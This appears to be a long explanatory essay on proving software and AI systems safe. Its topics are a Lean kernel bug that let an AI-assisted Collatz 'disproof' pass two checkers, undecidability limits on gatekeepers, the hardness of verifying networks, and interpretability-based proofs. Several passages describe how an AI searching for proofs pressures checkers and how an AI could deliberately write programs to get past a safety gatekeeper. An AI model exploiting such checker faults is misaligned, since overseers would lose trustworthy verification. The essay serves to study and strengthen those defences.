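The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Collatz conjectured that the procedure always reaches 1, and in nearly a century nobody has proved this or found a number for which it fails. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with the help of AI. It contained no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a second checker that another programmer had written independently in a different language.

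Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explains what had happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean assigns every expression a type, such as "whole number" or "proof of this statement", and the kernel checks a proof by checking that the types match. When the kernel processed a certain complicated kind of definition, it built a temporary version that left out some parts, and it never checked the types of those parts. A proof could therefore hide a nonsensical expression in them. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of "False", the statement that is false by definition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would also have proved the Collatz conjecture.

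Nanoda did check the part that the kernel had skipped, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that let through the expression hidden in the proof. Someone had reported and fixed the nanoda bug a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report.

When an AI searches for a proof, the checkers are in effect under attack, so their reliability depends on whether they have an exploitable fault, not on how often an ordinary proof would trigger it. Two checkers would give very strong protection against random errors. If each independently accepted one bad proof in a million, both would accept the same bad proof only once in a trillion. But an AI keeps trying until the checkers accept something, and if no true proof exists, they can only accept one that exploits their faults.

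Programmers repaired the kernel within an hour of Gopinathan's report, but there was less agreement about how to address the underlying problem. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof system Isabelle, argued in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Systems such as HOL Light derive complicated kinds of definition from a few simple principles, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction, whereas Lean builds those kinds of definition into its kernel. Paulson also doubted the value of second checkers because he had never heard of one catching a false proof that the main kernel had accepted.

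De Moura's account, published two days later, contains evidence against that second claim. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker helps if people keep both up to date. Paulson's first argument is harder to answer, because each feature in a kernel is one more place for a mistake.

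### Checkers with proofs of their own

In October Lean's developers released checkers that come with correctness proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes the first, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that one can interpret all the accepted definitions and theorems as true statements about sets. Since "False" is never true, con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The theorem rules out programming mistakes in the checker, such as the Collatz bug.

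The proof has to assume that set theory itself is consistent. Gödel's result, mentioned earlier with Löb's theorem, makes some such assumption unavoidable, and few mathematicians will worry about it. A more practical worry is that the proof about con-leche was checked by Lean's official kernel, the program that had just failed. But this would mislead people only if the proof were false and happened to exploit another bug in that kernel, and they can run the same proof through the other checkers.

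Con-leche can also go wrong if the compiler or runtime has a bug, like the one that fuzzing found in the verified zlib. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same procedure. Con-ron relies on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both.

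These checkers do not test whether a theorem's statement or the model of a machine is right, so even a verified checker would accept a weak specification. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The checkers also work only on Lean proofs, so Anthropic and Theorem's results still depend on the kernel of Rocq. Paulson mentions that people have found bugs of this sort in Rocq before.

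### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians believe a theorem because it has held up as colleagues read the proof, explained it to students, simplified it and used the result in other work, not merely because a proof exists. They objected that proofs about programs cannot earn confidence in this way, because they are long and dull and nobody reads or discusses them.

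The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports their view of mathematics. When a German prize for a proof was announced in 1908, people submitted 621 incorrect proofs in the first year. In 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof that looked right, and experts scrutinized it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year to repair it.

Machine checking answers the objection as far as errors in the steps are concerned. A checker applies the same rules to the ten-millionth line as to the first. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted the 17.4-million-line proof, although nobody can explain why it works.

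Yet people also learned other things by reading and discussing proofs. They noticed when a theorem was not quite the one everybody wanted, and they learned from a good explanation where else an idea would work. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a program into an automatic verifier and gets back the word "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program is provably correct, but not how reliable it will be in use, or what it will do in conditions beyond the limits of the specification. The same limits still apply to every theorem in Anthropic and Theorem's project.

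Proof checking is still a social process, but people now check the trusted base. Buzzard reads theorem statements, and strangers on the internet attack Lean's kernel and publish what they find. Anthropic invited the same kind of scrutiny when it released the trusted parts of its project. Checking these parts is a much better use of readers' time than reading 180 million lines of proof. But it works only if someone does the reading, and AI now produces theorems far faster than people can examine what they mean.

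De Millo and colleagues also doubted that verification could keep up with real programs, which change constantly. In 1979, and still in 2009, a small change to a program could require weeks of expert work on its proof. If an AI can redo the proof overnight, this part of the objection is much weaker.

### Ordinary programs and neural networks

The software in these projects is all made up of ordinary programs that people can specify. None of the theorems describes how a large neural network will behave, and making proofs easier to produce will not alone change that.

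Claude could turn fuzz tests into theorems because a crash is a failure in any program, but a chatbot can give someone dangerous medical advice without crashing. For Signal, the agents could use exact definitions of secrecy that cryptographers had worked on since the 1980s. Nobody has a comparable definition of harmful advice, which would have to account for who reads the advice and what they do next.

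A second difficulty would remain even with a perfect specification. The proof about the copying program relied on an invariant, which existed because a programmer had added the check on $n$ for a reason. Nearly every working program contains many such reasons, and a proof makes them explicit. Training leaves no record of why any particular weight in a network has its value. Researchers have proved narrow facts about networks, such as that small changes to an image do not alter a decision, but they have no invariant that would imply a language model never helps with a crime.

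Unlike the network itself, the sandbox around an AI is an ordinary program, and someone could try to prove that nothing running inside it can change a file outside. Such a theorem would hold for any weights, however capable or badly behaved the network. It would not cover what an agent does with the access people have given it, such as what it writes in emails it is allowed to send.

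## Theorems that no procedure can certify every AI system

Each of the software proofs of 2026 concerns one program. A regulator might want a general procedure that takes the code of any AI system and always correctly determines whether the system is safe. Alan Turing's 1936 results and Henry Rice's 1953 results rule this out, and several papers from 2026 apply such results to AI.

### Rice's theorem

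According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a certain file. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how the program is written, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check. One example of a behavioural property in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) is whether an agent ever acts outside its allowed set of actions.

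The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose an algorithm D could do this. Then someone could write a program G that takes a program's code and uses D to determine whether that program halts when given its own code. G runs forever if D outputs "halts", and halts otherwise. D is therefore wrong about whether G halts when given its own code, so no such D exists.

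Now suppose a checker could determine for every program whether it ever performs action A. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program that does the following:

1. It simulates M on w, in such a way that nothing M does has any effect outside the simulation.
2. If the simulation ends, it performs A.

The new program performs A exactly when M halts on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This holds even if the checker can read the code and has unlimited time. The same construction works for other behavioural properties if step 2 is replaced with suitable behaviour.

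Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining the term "unverifiability" in 2017. Yampolskiy used it informally for the claim that nobody can fully verify proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. One of his reasons was that every verifier needs another verifier to check it, without end. The theorems of 2026 make parts of this claim precise, and their significance depends on which systems and procedures they cover.

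### What a finite rulebook misses

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether they may run. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and each approval needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem is that every sound rulebook fails to approve at least one safe program.

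The proof constructs such a program, $q$. It searches through all possible certificates for one that approves $q$ itself, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook approved $q$, then $q$ would find the certificate and perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never approves $q$, so $q$ searches forever and is safe. If the code that checks certificates is $n$ bits long, $q$ is longer by only a fixed amount.

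A gatekeeper can confirm any violation of the rule "never perform A" by running the program until it performs A. This method fails for some other rules, such as the rule that every request must eventually get an answer. A finite record cannot show that a program breaks this rule, because the answer may still come, or that it obeys the rule, because the next request may go unanswered.

Pérez-Acle also gives an example that involves no self-reference. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, although there are no exceptions below $4 \times 10^{18}$. Certifying this program as safe would require proving the conjecture.

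The problem becomes solvable if only a program's first $T$ steps count, because the gatekeeper can run the program for $T$ steps and observe what it does. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within $T$ steps, the prediction is wrong.

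Such cases were rare among 2.2 million random programs that Pérez-Acle generated. Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. This is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about an AI trying to get a program past the gatekeeper, because it could write the difficult cases on purpose.

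### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. A fixed rule $\Phi$ turns the code of any program $x$ into the code of its successor, $\Phi(x)$. No algorithm can determine for every $x$ whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ are both safe or both unsafe if $\Phi$ meets two conditions. It must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and the successor's behaviour must depend only on the original's behaviour, not on how the original's code is written. Under these conditions, "$\Phi$ leaves this program's safety unchanged" is itself a behavioural property, so Rice's theorem applies.

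Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that a program that never produces output is unsafe. This assumption is odd if safety means never performing action A, but the argument doesn't need it. Rice's theorem requires only that the rule changes the safety of some programs but not others.

The larger conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, does not follow. The theorem covers only rules that sometimes make safe programs unsafe. Suppose that a system can rewrite everything except a filter that blocks action A. Its behaviour may go on changing forever, yet someone who has verified the filter and whatever protects it knows that the system will never perform A. (Löb's theorem raises a separate difficulty, for a system that has to approve its own successors by proof.)

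Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second general AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, the same regress Yampolskiy describes. Proof checkers offer a way to stop this regress, because a checker like Lean's kernel does not rewrite itself and is far simpler than the AI that finds the proofs.

### A theorem about complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, takes a different route. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string of bits $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million. In Hasan's theorem, $x$ records an input to an AI, the AI's output and a policy, and $P(x)$ means that the output complies with the policy. For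 every sound formal theory whose proofs a computer can list, there is a threshold such that, for every $n$ above it and every $x$, the theory cannot prove

$$P(x) \text{ and } K(x) > n.$$

To see why, suppose a program searches the theory's proofs until it finds one of a statement like this, and then prints $x$. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so when $n$ is large the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits. It would therefore print a string that, according to the proof it found, no program that short can print.

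The theorem is correct, but it has little to do with policies. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the second half of the statement, $K(x) > n$, is unprovable on its own for large $n$. Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant record of high complexity. This is a claim about $P(x)$ alone, and it is false for some policies. For example, if the policy is that the record must end in a zero, half of all strings comply, including many of high complexity, and a checker can certify every one of them by reading its last bit.

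### Networks of a fixed size

Rice's theorem is about programs that can use unlimited time and memory. A deployed language model has a fixed context window, which limits how much text it can take in, and calculates with limited precision. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to such a model. In principle someone could check every possible input, so the question is how long verification takes.

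Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. One such property is that no input within a certain range pushes the output above a limit. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution, here an input that breaks the limit, is quick to check, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

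If we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is a linear formula and easy to analyse. The difficulty is that each unit may or may not output zero, so 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Agarwal uses this result to derive a trilemma. If P ≠ NP, no procedure can be sound, complete and fast (polynomial-time) for all ReLU networks. A procedure can have any two of these properties. A solver that works through all the combinations is sound and complete, but may take exponential time. A fast method can be sound if it is allowed to return no answer in some cases. Testing is fast and complete, but unsound.

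Agarwal also gives an argument meant to hold even if P = NP. Like the theorems about black-box tests, it relies on a safe system and an unsafe one that behave identically on every input tried, so it does not apply to verifiers that read the weights. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for numbers above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. No finite set of trial inputs separates all the aligned systems from the misaligned ones, but a verifier that can read $\theta$ can check alignment by comparing it with 0.05.

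Language models are transformers, a type of network that combines information from different positions in a text. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified kind in which each position draws on exactly one other at a time. They proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete to determine whether such a transformer accepts any text at all, or whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size. No polynomial-time method can solve either problem for every such transformer, and this does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

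The proof relies on transformers that work as enormous counters. A fairly small transformer can reject every text shorter than $2^{2^n}$ symbols and still accept some longer one. For $n = 10$, that is more than $10^{308}$ symbols, which no real model could process. If a context window limits the text's length, any counterexample is short enough to check by running the model. The problem is then back in NP, provided the window's length counts towards the problem's size. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot contain such large counters and are therefore easier to verify.

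Gumbau Mezquita has two further results about finite systems. The first is that an algorithm can always determine whether a system meets its specification in a fixed finite environment, but for some specifications the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The second, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, is that no algorithm can determine for every specification whether it holds in all finite environments, however large. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't apply if a developer needs a guarantee only for machines up to some maximum size, because there are finitely many of them, but checking them may still take an impossible amount of computing time.

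Worst-case hardness means that every method is slow on some networks, but not which ones, so on its own it implies almost nothing about a given network. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Großmann, who argues that alignment is unsolvable, agrees that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. But nothing guarantees that trained networks are among the easy cases, and people can find out only by trying to verify them.

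### From every system to one system

The impossibility theorems have the form "for every verifier $V$, there is a system $S$ on which it fails". It is tempting to read them as "there is a system on which every verifier fails", but these are different claims:

$$\forall V\, \exists S:\; V \text{ fails on } S \qquad \text{does not imply} \qquad \exists S\, \forall V:\; V \text{ fails on } S.$$

The rulebook cannot approve Pérez-Acle's program $q$, but people who know that the rulebook is sound can prove in a few lines that $q$ is safe. If they added $q$ to the approved programs, the new rulebook would still be sound, but it would fail to approve some other safe program.

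The no-crash proofs are a practical example. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will crash, but Claude proved that many particular programs do not. It could do this because their programmers had built in the reasons a proof needs.

A verifier can therefore be useful if it is sound and rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Type checkers, which many programming languages use to catch errors before a program runs, work this way. They typically reject a program that adds a number to a piece of text, even if the program can never reach that line, and the programmer rewrites it. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system that lets people add small programs to the core of Linux. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. More generally, a gatekeeper needs a checkable set of programs that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, but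 the set need not include every safe program.

How much this limit matters in practice depends on how many good systems the verifier rejects, since one that rejected every capable language model would be sound but useless. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a very simple kind and tested a rule that admits only machines with no forbidden action anywhere in them. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

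### Systems built to be checked

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can verify every AI system, and conclude that developers should build systems in a way that makes verification possible, much as programmers can rewrite code that fails a type check. Developers would start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

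One of their designs filters outputs with a "judge" function $J(i, o)$, which returns "true" if output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$. The system runs a network, applies $J$ to the result, and replaces any rejected output with a default that $J$ accepts. Every output the system returns therefore satisfies $J$, whatever the network does.

This works only if the network always finishes, because $J$ cannot check an output that never arrives. An ordinary network stops after a fixed number of calculations, but an agent that runs a model in a loop may go on forever. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that ends the process after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a goal that loses value over time, so that stopping eventually becomes the best choice. The counter is the better guarantee because it works even if the agent has a goal other than the intended one.

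Melo and colleagues also write that if a system is certain to halt, people can determine its other properties. This is true only if the inputs are also limited in size. Consider a program that receives a number $n$, simulates another program M for $n$ steps, and performs action A if M has halted by then. This program halts for every $n$, but to know that it never performs A, one has to know that M never halts. If inputs have at most $L$ bits, a computer can in principle try all $2^L$ of them, although this soon takes far too long as $L$ grows.

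Melo and colleagues acknowledge that being able to determine whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned, and in practice the main difficulty is defining $J$. The guarantee is valuable if $J$ limits the speed of a robot arm, but if $J$ is a trained classifier that looks for harmful text, the proof shows only that the classifier accepted every output. Outputs that are each acceptable can also do harm together, unless $J$ takes earlier outputs into account.

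### What the restrictions cost

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system restricted enough for people to certify is no longer the general AI they wanted. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents a similar choice. People can limit AI to what they can verify, accept some risk they cannot rule out, or look for new approaches to safety.

How much generality a system loses depends on the restriction. Requiring it to halt removes almost none. Melo and colleagues mention $2^{80}$ steps as a reasonable limit, and a computer running a billion steps a second would take 38 million years to reach it. But a limit that high does very little to make the system easier to check. Restrictions that help more, such as using a small network or allowing only a short list of actions, also rule out more of what people might want the system to do.

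The trade-off is much less severe for tasks where an exact judge already exists. When an AI searches for a proof in Lean, the kernel serves as $J$, so the network can be as large and general as its developers like, and nobody has to verify it. The same is true when an AI writes a program and must prove that the program meets a specification. But nobody can write an exact judge for medical advice or for a negotiation by email, and people want general AI partly for work like that. For such work the objection still holds, and people have to choose between a restricted system with a strong guarantee and a more general one with weaker evidence.

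## Intelligibility: explanations of a network checked by proof

In an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a bank denies discriminating against black applicants because its algorithm never receives an applicant's race. The bank could prove that two applicants with identical forms get the same decision whatever their races, but this proof would not explain why it approves fewer and fewer black applicants.

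A statistical audit can establish that the outcomes differ. Suppose that five of the ten equally qualified applicants are white and five are black, and that the algorithm accepts exactly the white ones. An algorithm that picked five people at random would do this only once in 252 tries. The audit still gives no reason, but an auditor who reads the algorithm and finds that address stands in for race knows what to prove. If $f(x,d)$ is the decision for an applicant with address $d$ and other details $x$, the claim that address plays no part is

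$$f(x,d) = f(x,d') \quad\text{for all } x, d \text{ and } d'.$$

The claim is false for the bank's present algorithm, and an attempt to prove it may turn up two applications that differ only in address and get different decisions. The bank could then build an algorithm for which the claim is true, but some other item on the form might act as a proxy for race. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention that an algorithm might penalize people for their first names. No theorem about $f$ can establish how closely names correlate with race, because that is a fact about the bank's customers. The proof's usefulness is therefore limited by how well the auditor knows what to look for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also worry that bureaucrats could use the "provably disinterested judgment" of an expert system to escape blame, and the bank's theorem about race would be well suited to that use.

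### Explanations as hypotheses

A decision tree is easy to read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make neural networks readable too, by working out from the weights what algorithm a network has learned. They often study single neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, which later parts of the network use. Researchers might hypothesize that a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado. To test this, they can set its activation to zero, which they call ablation, and measure whether the model gets worse at questions about Colorado. They can also "patch" the neuron, replacing its activation with one recorded on a different text.

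These experiments are limited, as tests usually are, to the texts that somebody tried. Ablation has a further problem, which is that the neuron may never be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero may change the output for reasons unrelated to Colorado.

Until recently, many researchers thought that single neurons were too muddled to explain. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often train a second network to stand in for part of the first. Its units, called features, are rarely active and are easier to label. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that training this second network is mostly unnecessary. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now attributes the neuron's responses to a V shape that cats' faces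 and the fronts of cars share.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these units had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

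Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others then tested a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the parts they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

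*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated texts, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

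A network of clear neurons can still be too big to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error within 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per text fragment in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

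Average error is also the wrong measure for a proof. A rare harmful behaviour could depend on the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off, and the average would hardly change.

Many practical uses require much less understanding of a network than a proof does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). This change is a reasonable response to current problems, but it leaves fewer people working on the kind of understanding a proof would need.

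### A proof built from an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were the first to turn an explanation of a transformer into proofs about how well it performs. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and one attention head, the component that combines information from different positions. The networks were trained from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

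Each theorem states that a network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number $b$. A mathematical argument proves that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a result above the true accuracy. A computer then runs this calculation on one network to get $b$. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

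The longest proof requires no understanding of how the network works. The computer runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, which takes around $2^{47}$ operations and gives the exact accuracy.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the networks operate. The attention head gives larger numbers in the input more weight. For example, 50 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 49. The largest number therefore dominates, and the head copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The networks also have a direct path from the last number to the output, but it has little effect.

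This structure makes most of the 17 million checks unnecessary. Take an input $(m,a,b,q)$, where $m$ is the largest number and $q$ is the last, and pick any wrong answer. Let $S$ be the wrong answer's lead over the right one, multiplied by the total attention weight. The total is positive, so the network prefers the right answer exactly when $S$ is negative. If order is ignored, $S$ is a sum with one term for each number in the input, and therefore

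$$S(m,a,b,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(m,a,a,q) + S(m,b,b,q)\big].$$

If the network is right about $(m,a,a,q)$ and $(m,b,b,q)$, both terms in the brackets are negative for every wrong answer, so the network must also be right about $(m,a,b,q)$. The computer only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst possible order. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than before, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average. The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because, if the network fails on $(m,a,a,q)$, the proof has to count $(m,a,b,q)$ as a failure too, even if the network gets it right.

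The saving grows with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The shorter method takes under two minutes to prove an accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The shortest ones find the worst case for each part of the network separately and add the results, without going through combinations of three numbers. The total can be far below the true worst case. Suppose one part contributes $10y$ and another $-10y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. The sum is always zero, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, so adding them gives −10. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mainly on $y$ can move its average for each $y$ into the first part before taking minimums, which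 removes the false −10. This correction doubled the guarantee for the networks with about the same amount of computation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Parts bounded separately, with correction | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
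| Parts bounded separately, without correction | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column gives the number of quantities that the explanation does not determine and the computer has to look up. Trying every input leaves all 64 output scores undetermined for each of the $64^4$ inputs. Proofs that use more understanding leave fewer quantities undetermined and tend to be shorter.

Understanding also affects how good the guarantee is. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends on a single pattern, the size of the number. Networks that fit this assumption more closely got better guarantees from proofs of the same length. However, even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, fit explained only about 41 per cent of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general way to grade explanations. This method has an advantage over asking people whether an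 explanation is convincing, because an explanation that leaves out something important will not give a short proof with a tight bound.

Noise prevented better short proofs. The main pattern in the attention head is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the remainder has no structure that the researchers could describe. Attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights together. Replacing each table with its main pattern introduces a small error in each, and the proof's bound on the total error must cover the worst way these errors could combine. That bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

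If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically around 100 in magnitude, but a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 10,000. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for why the real errors stay small. If so, better interpretability tools would not be enough to make worst-case proofs short.

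### Proofs about the explanations themselves

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that Gross and colleagues succeeded "with great difficulty", and says that interpretability falls well short of what verifying large general systems would require. Since then, researchers have mostly tried to prove the more modest claim that an explanation matches the network.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses proof to check circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that supposedly produce a behaviour. The method joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. A verification tool then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a region around some sample images. Circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.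 So far, the method has worked on vision models of the size normally used in verification research, which are far smaller than leading language models.

Even a proved match can mislead. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with six units and two yes-or-no inputs. In a version adapted to the bank, the inputs are whether an applicant lives in a poor district and whether the applicant repaid earlier loans. The network's output always equals the repayment record. One unit copies that record, so it is a correct circuit on its own. Two other units also form a correct circuit. One copies the district, the other computes whether the two inputs differ, and together they recover the repayment record. This second circuit fails if either unit is removed. An auditor who saw only the second circuit might conclude that the district affects the decision, although changing the district never changes the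 decision.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the stand-in networks in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one example, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen described pathogens, but after a small change of wording they described workplace culture. An auditor relying on those features would have let the reworded request through. In the worst layer of the language model GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left about 8 of the 20 strongest features in place for one type of stand-in and about 16 for another.

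Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on how far a stand-in's output can differ from the values it is meant to reproduce, for all inputs in a region that contains the synonyms. Training the stand-in with these proofs in mind reduced the limit by about 90 per cent. Still, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived every change of wording. GPT-2's own erratic behaviour may be part of the reason, since 21 per cent of the single-word replacements changed its prediction of the next word, and a faithful explanation would reflect such changes. The proofs also treat one layer at a time, so they do not yet provide a guarantee about the whole model.

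### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to avoid proofs about large networks, whose workings they consider "far too messy". They argue that the advantage of neural networks lies in learning, because training can improve the weights by small steps, whereas nobody can search all possible programs that way. After training, a network is only one of many ways to carry out a calculation. An AI could therefore work out what algorithm the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. People would run the code, with a proof that it meets a specification, in place of the network. (This is one part of a wider plan for computers that refuse to run unproved code.)

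With this approach, a mistake in interpreting the network may make the code less capable, but it cannot invalidate the guarantee, because the proof is about the code that actually runs.

In 2024 Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and others built a system that automatically translated small networks into Python. It produced working programs for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. These tasks had short solutions, but there may be no short program for most of what a language model has learned. If its abilities rest on a huge number of loosely connected facts and habits, a complete translation could be as long as the weights and no easier to read. Nobody would have a specification to check it against either. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI might need to be as capable as a person before it could turn all its own knowledge into code, in which case the method could come too late.

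The bank is in a much better position. A loan application has perhaps a few dozen inputs, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that readable models often predict about as well as complicated ones on such data. If she is right, the bank could use a readable model from the start.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has proposed relaxing the standard of proof instead. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC suggested studying heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by presuming that things are independent until someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, such an argument may have to be revised.

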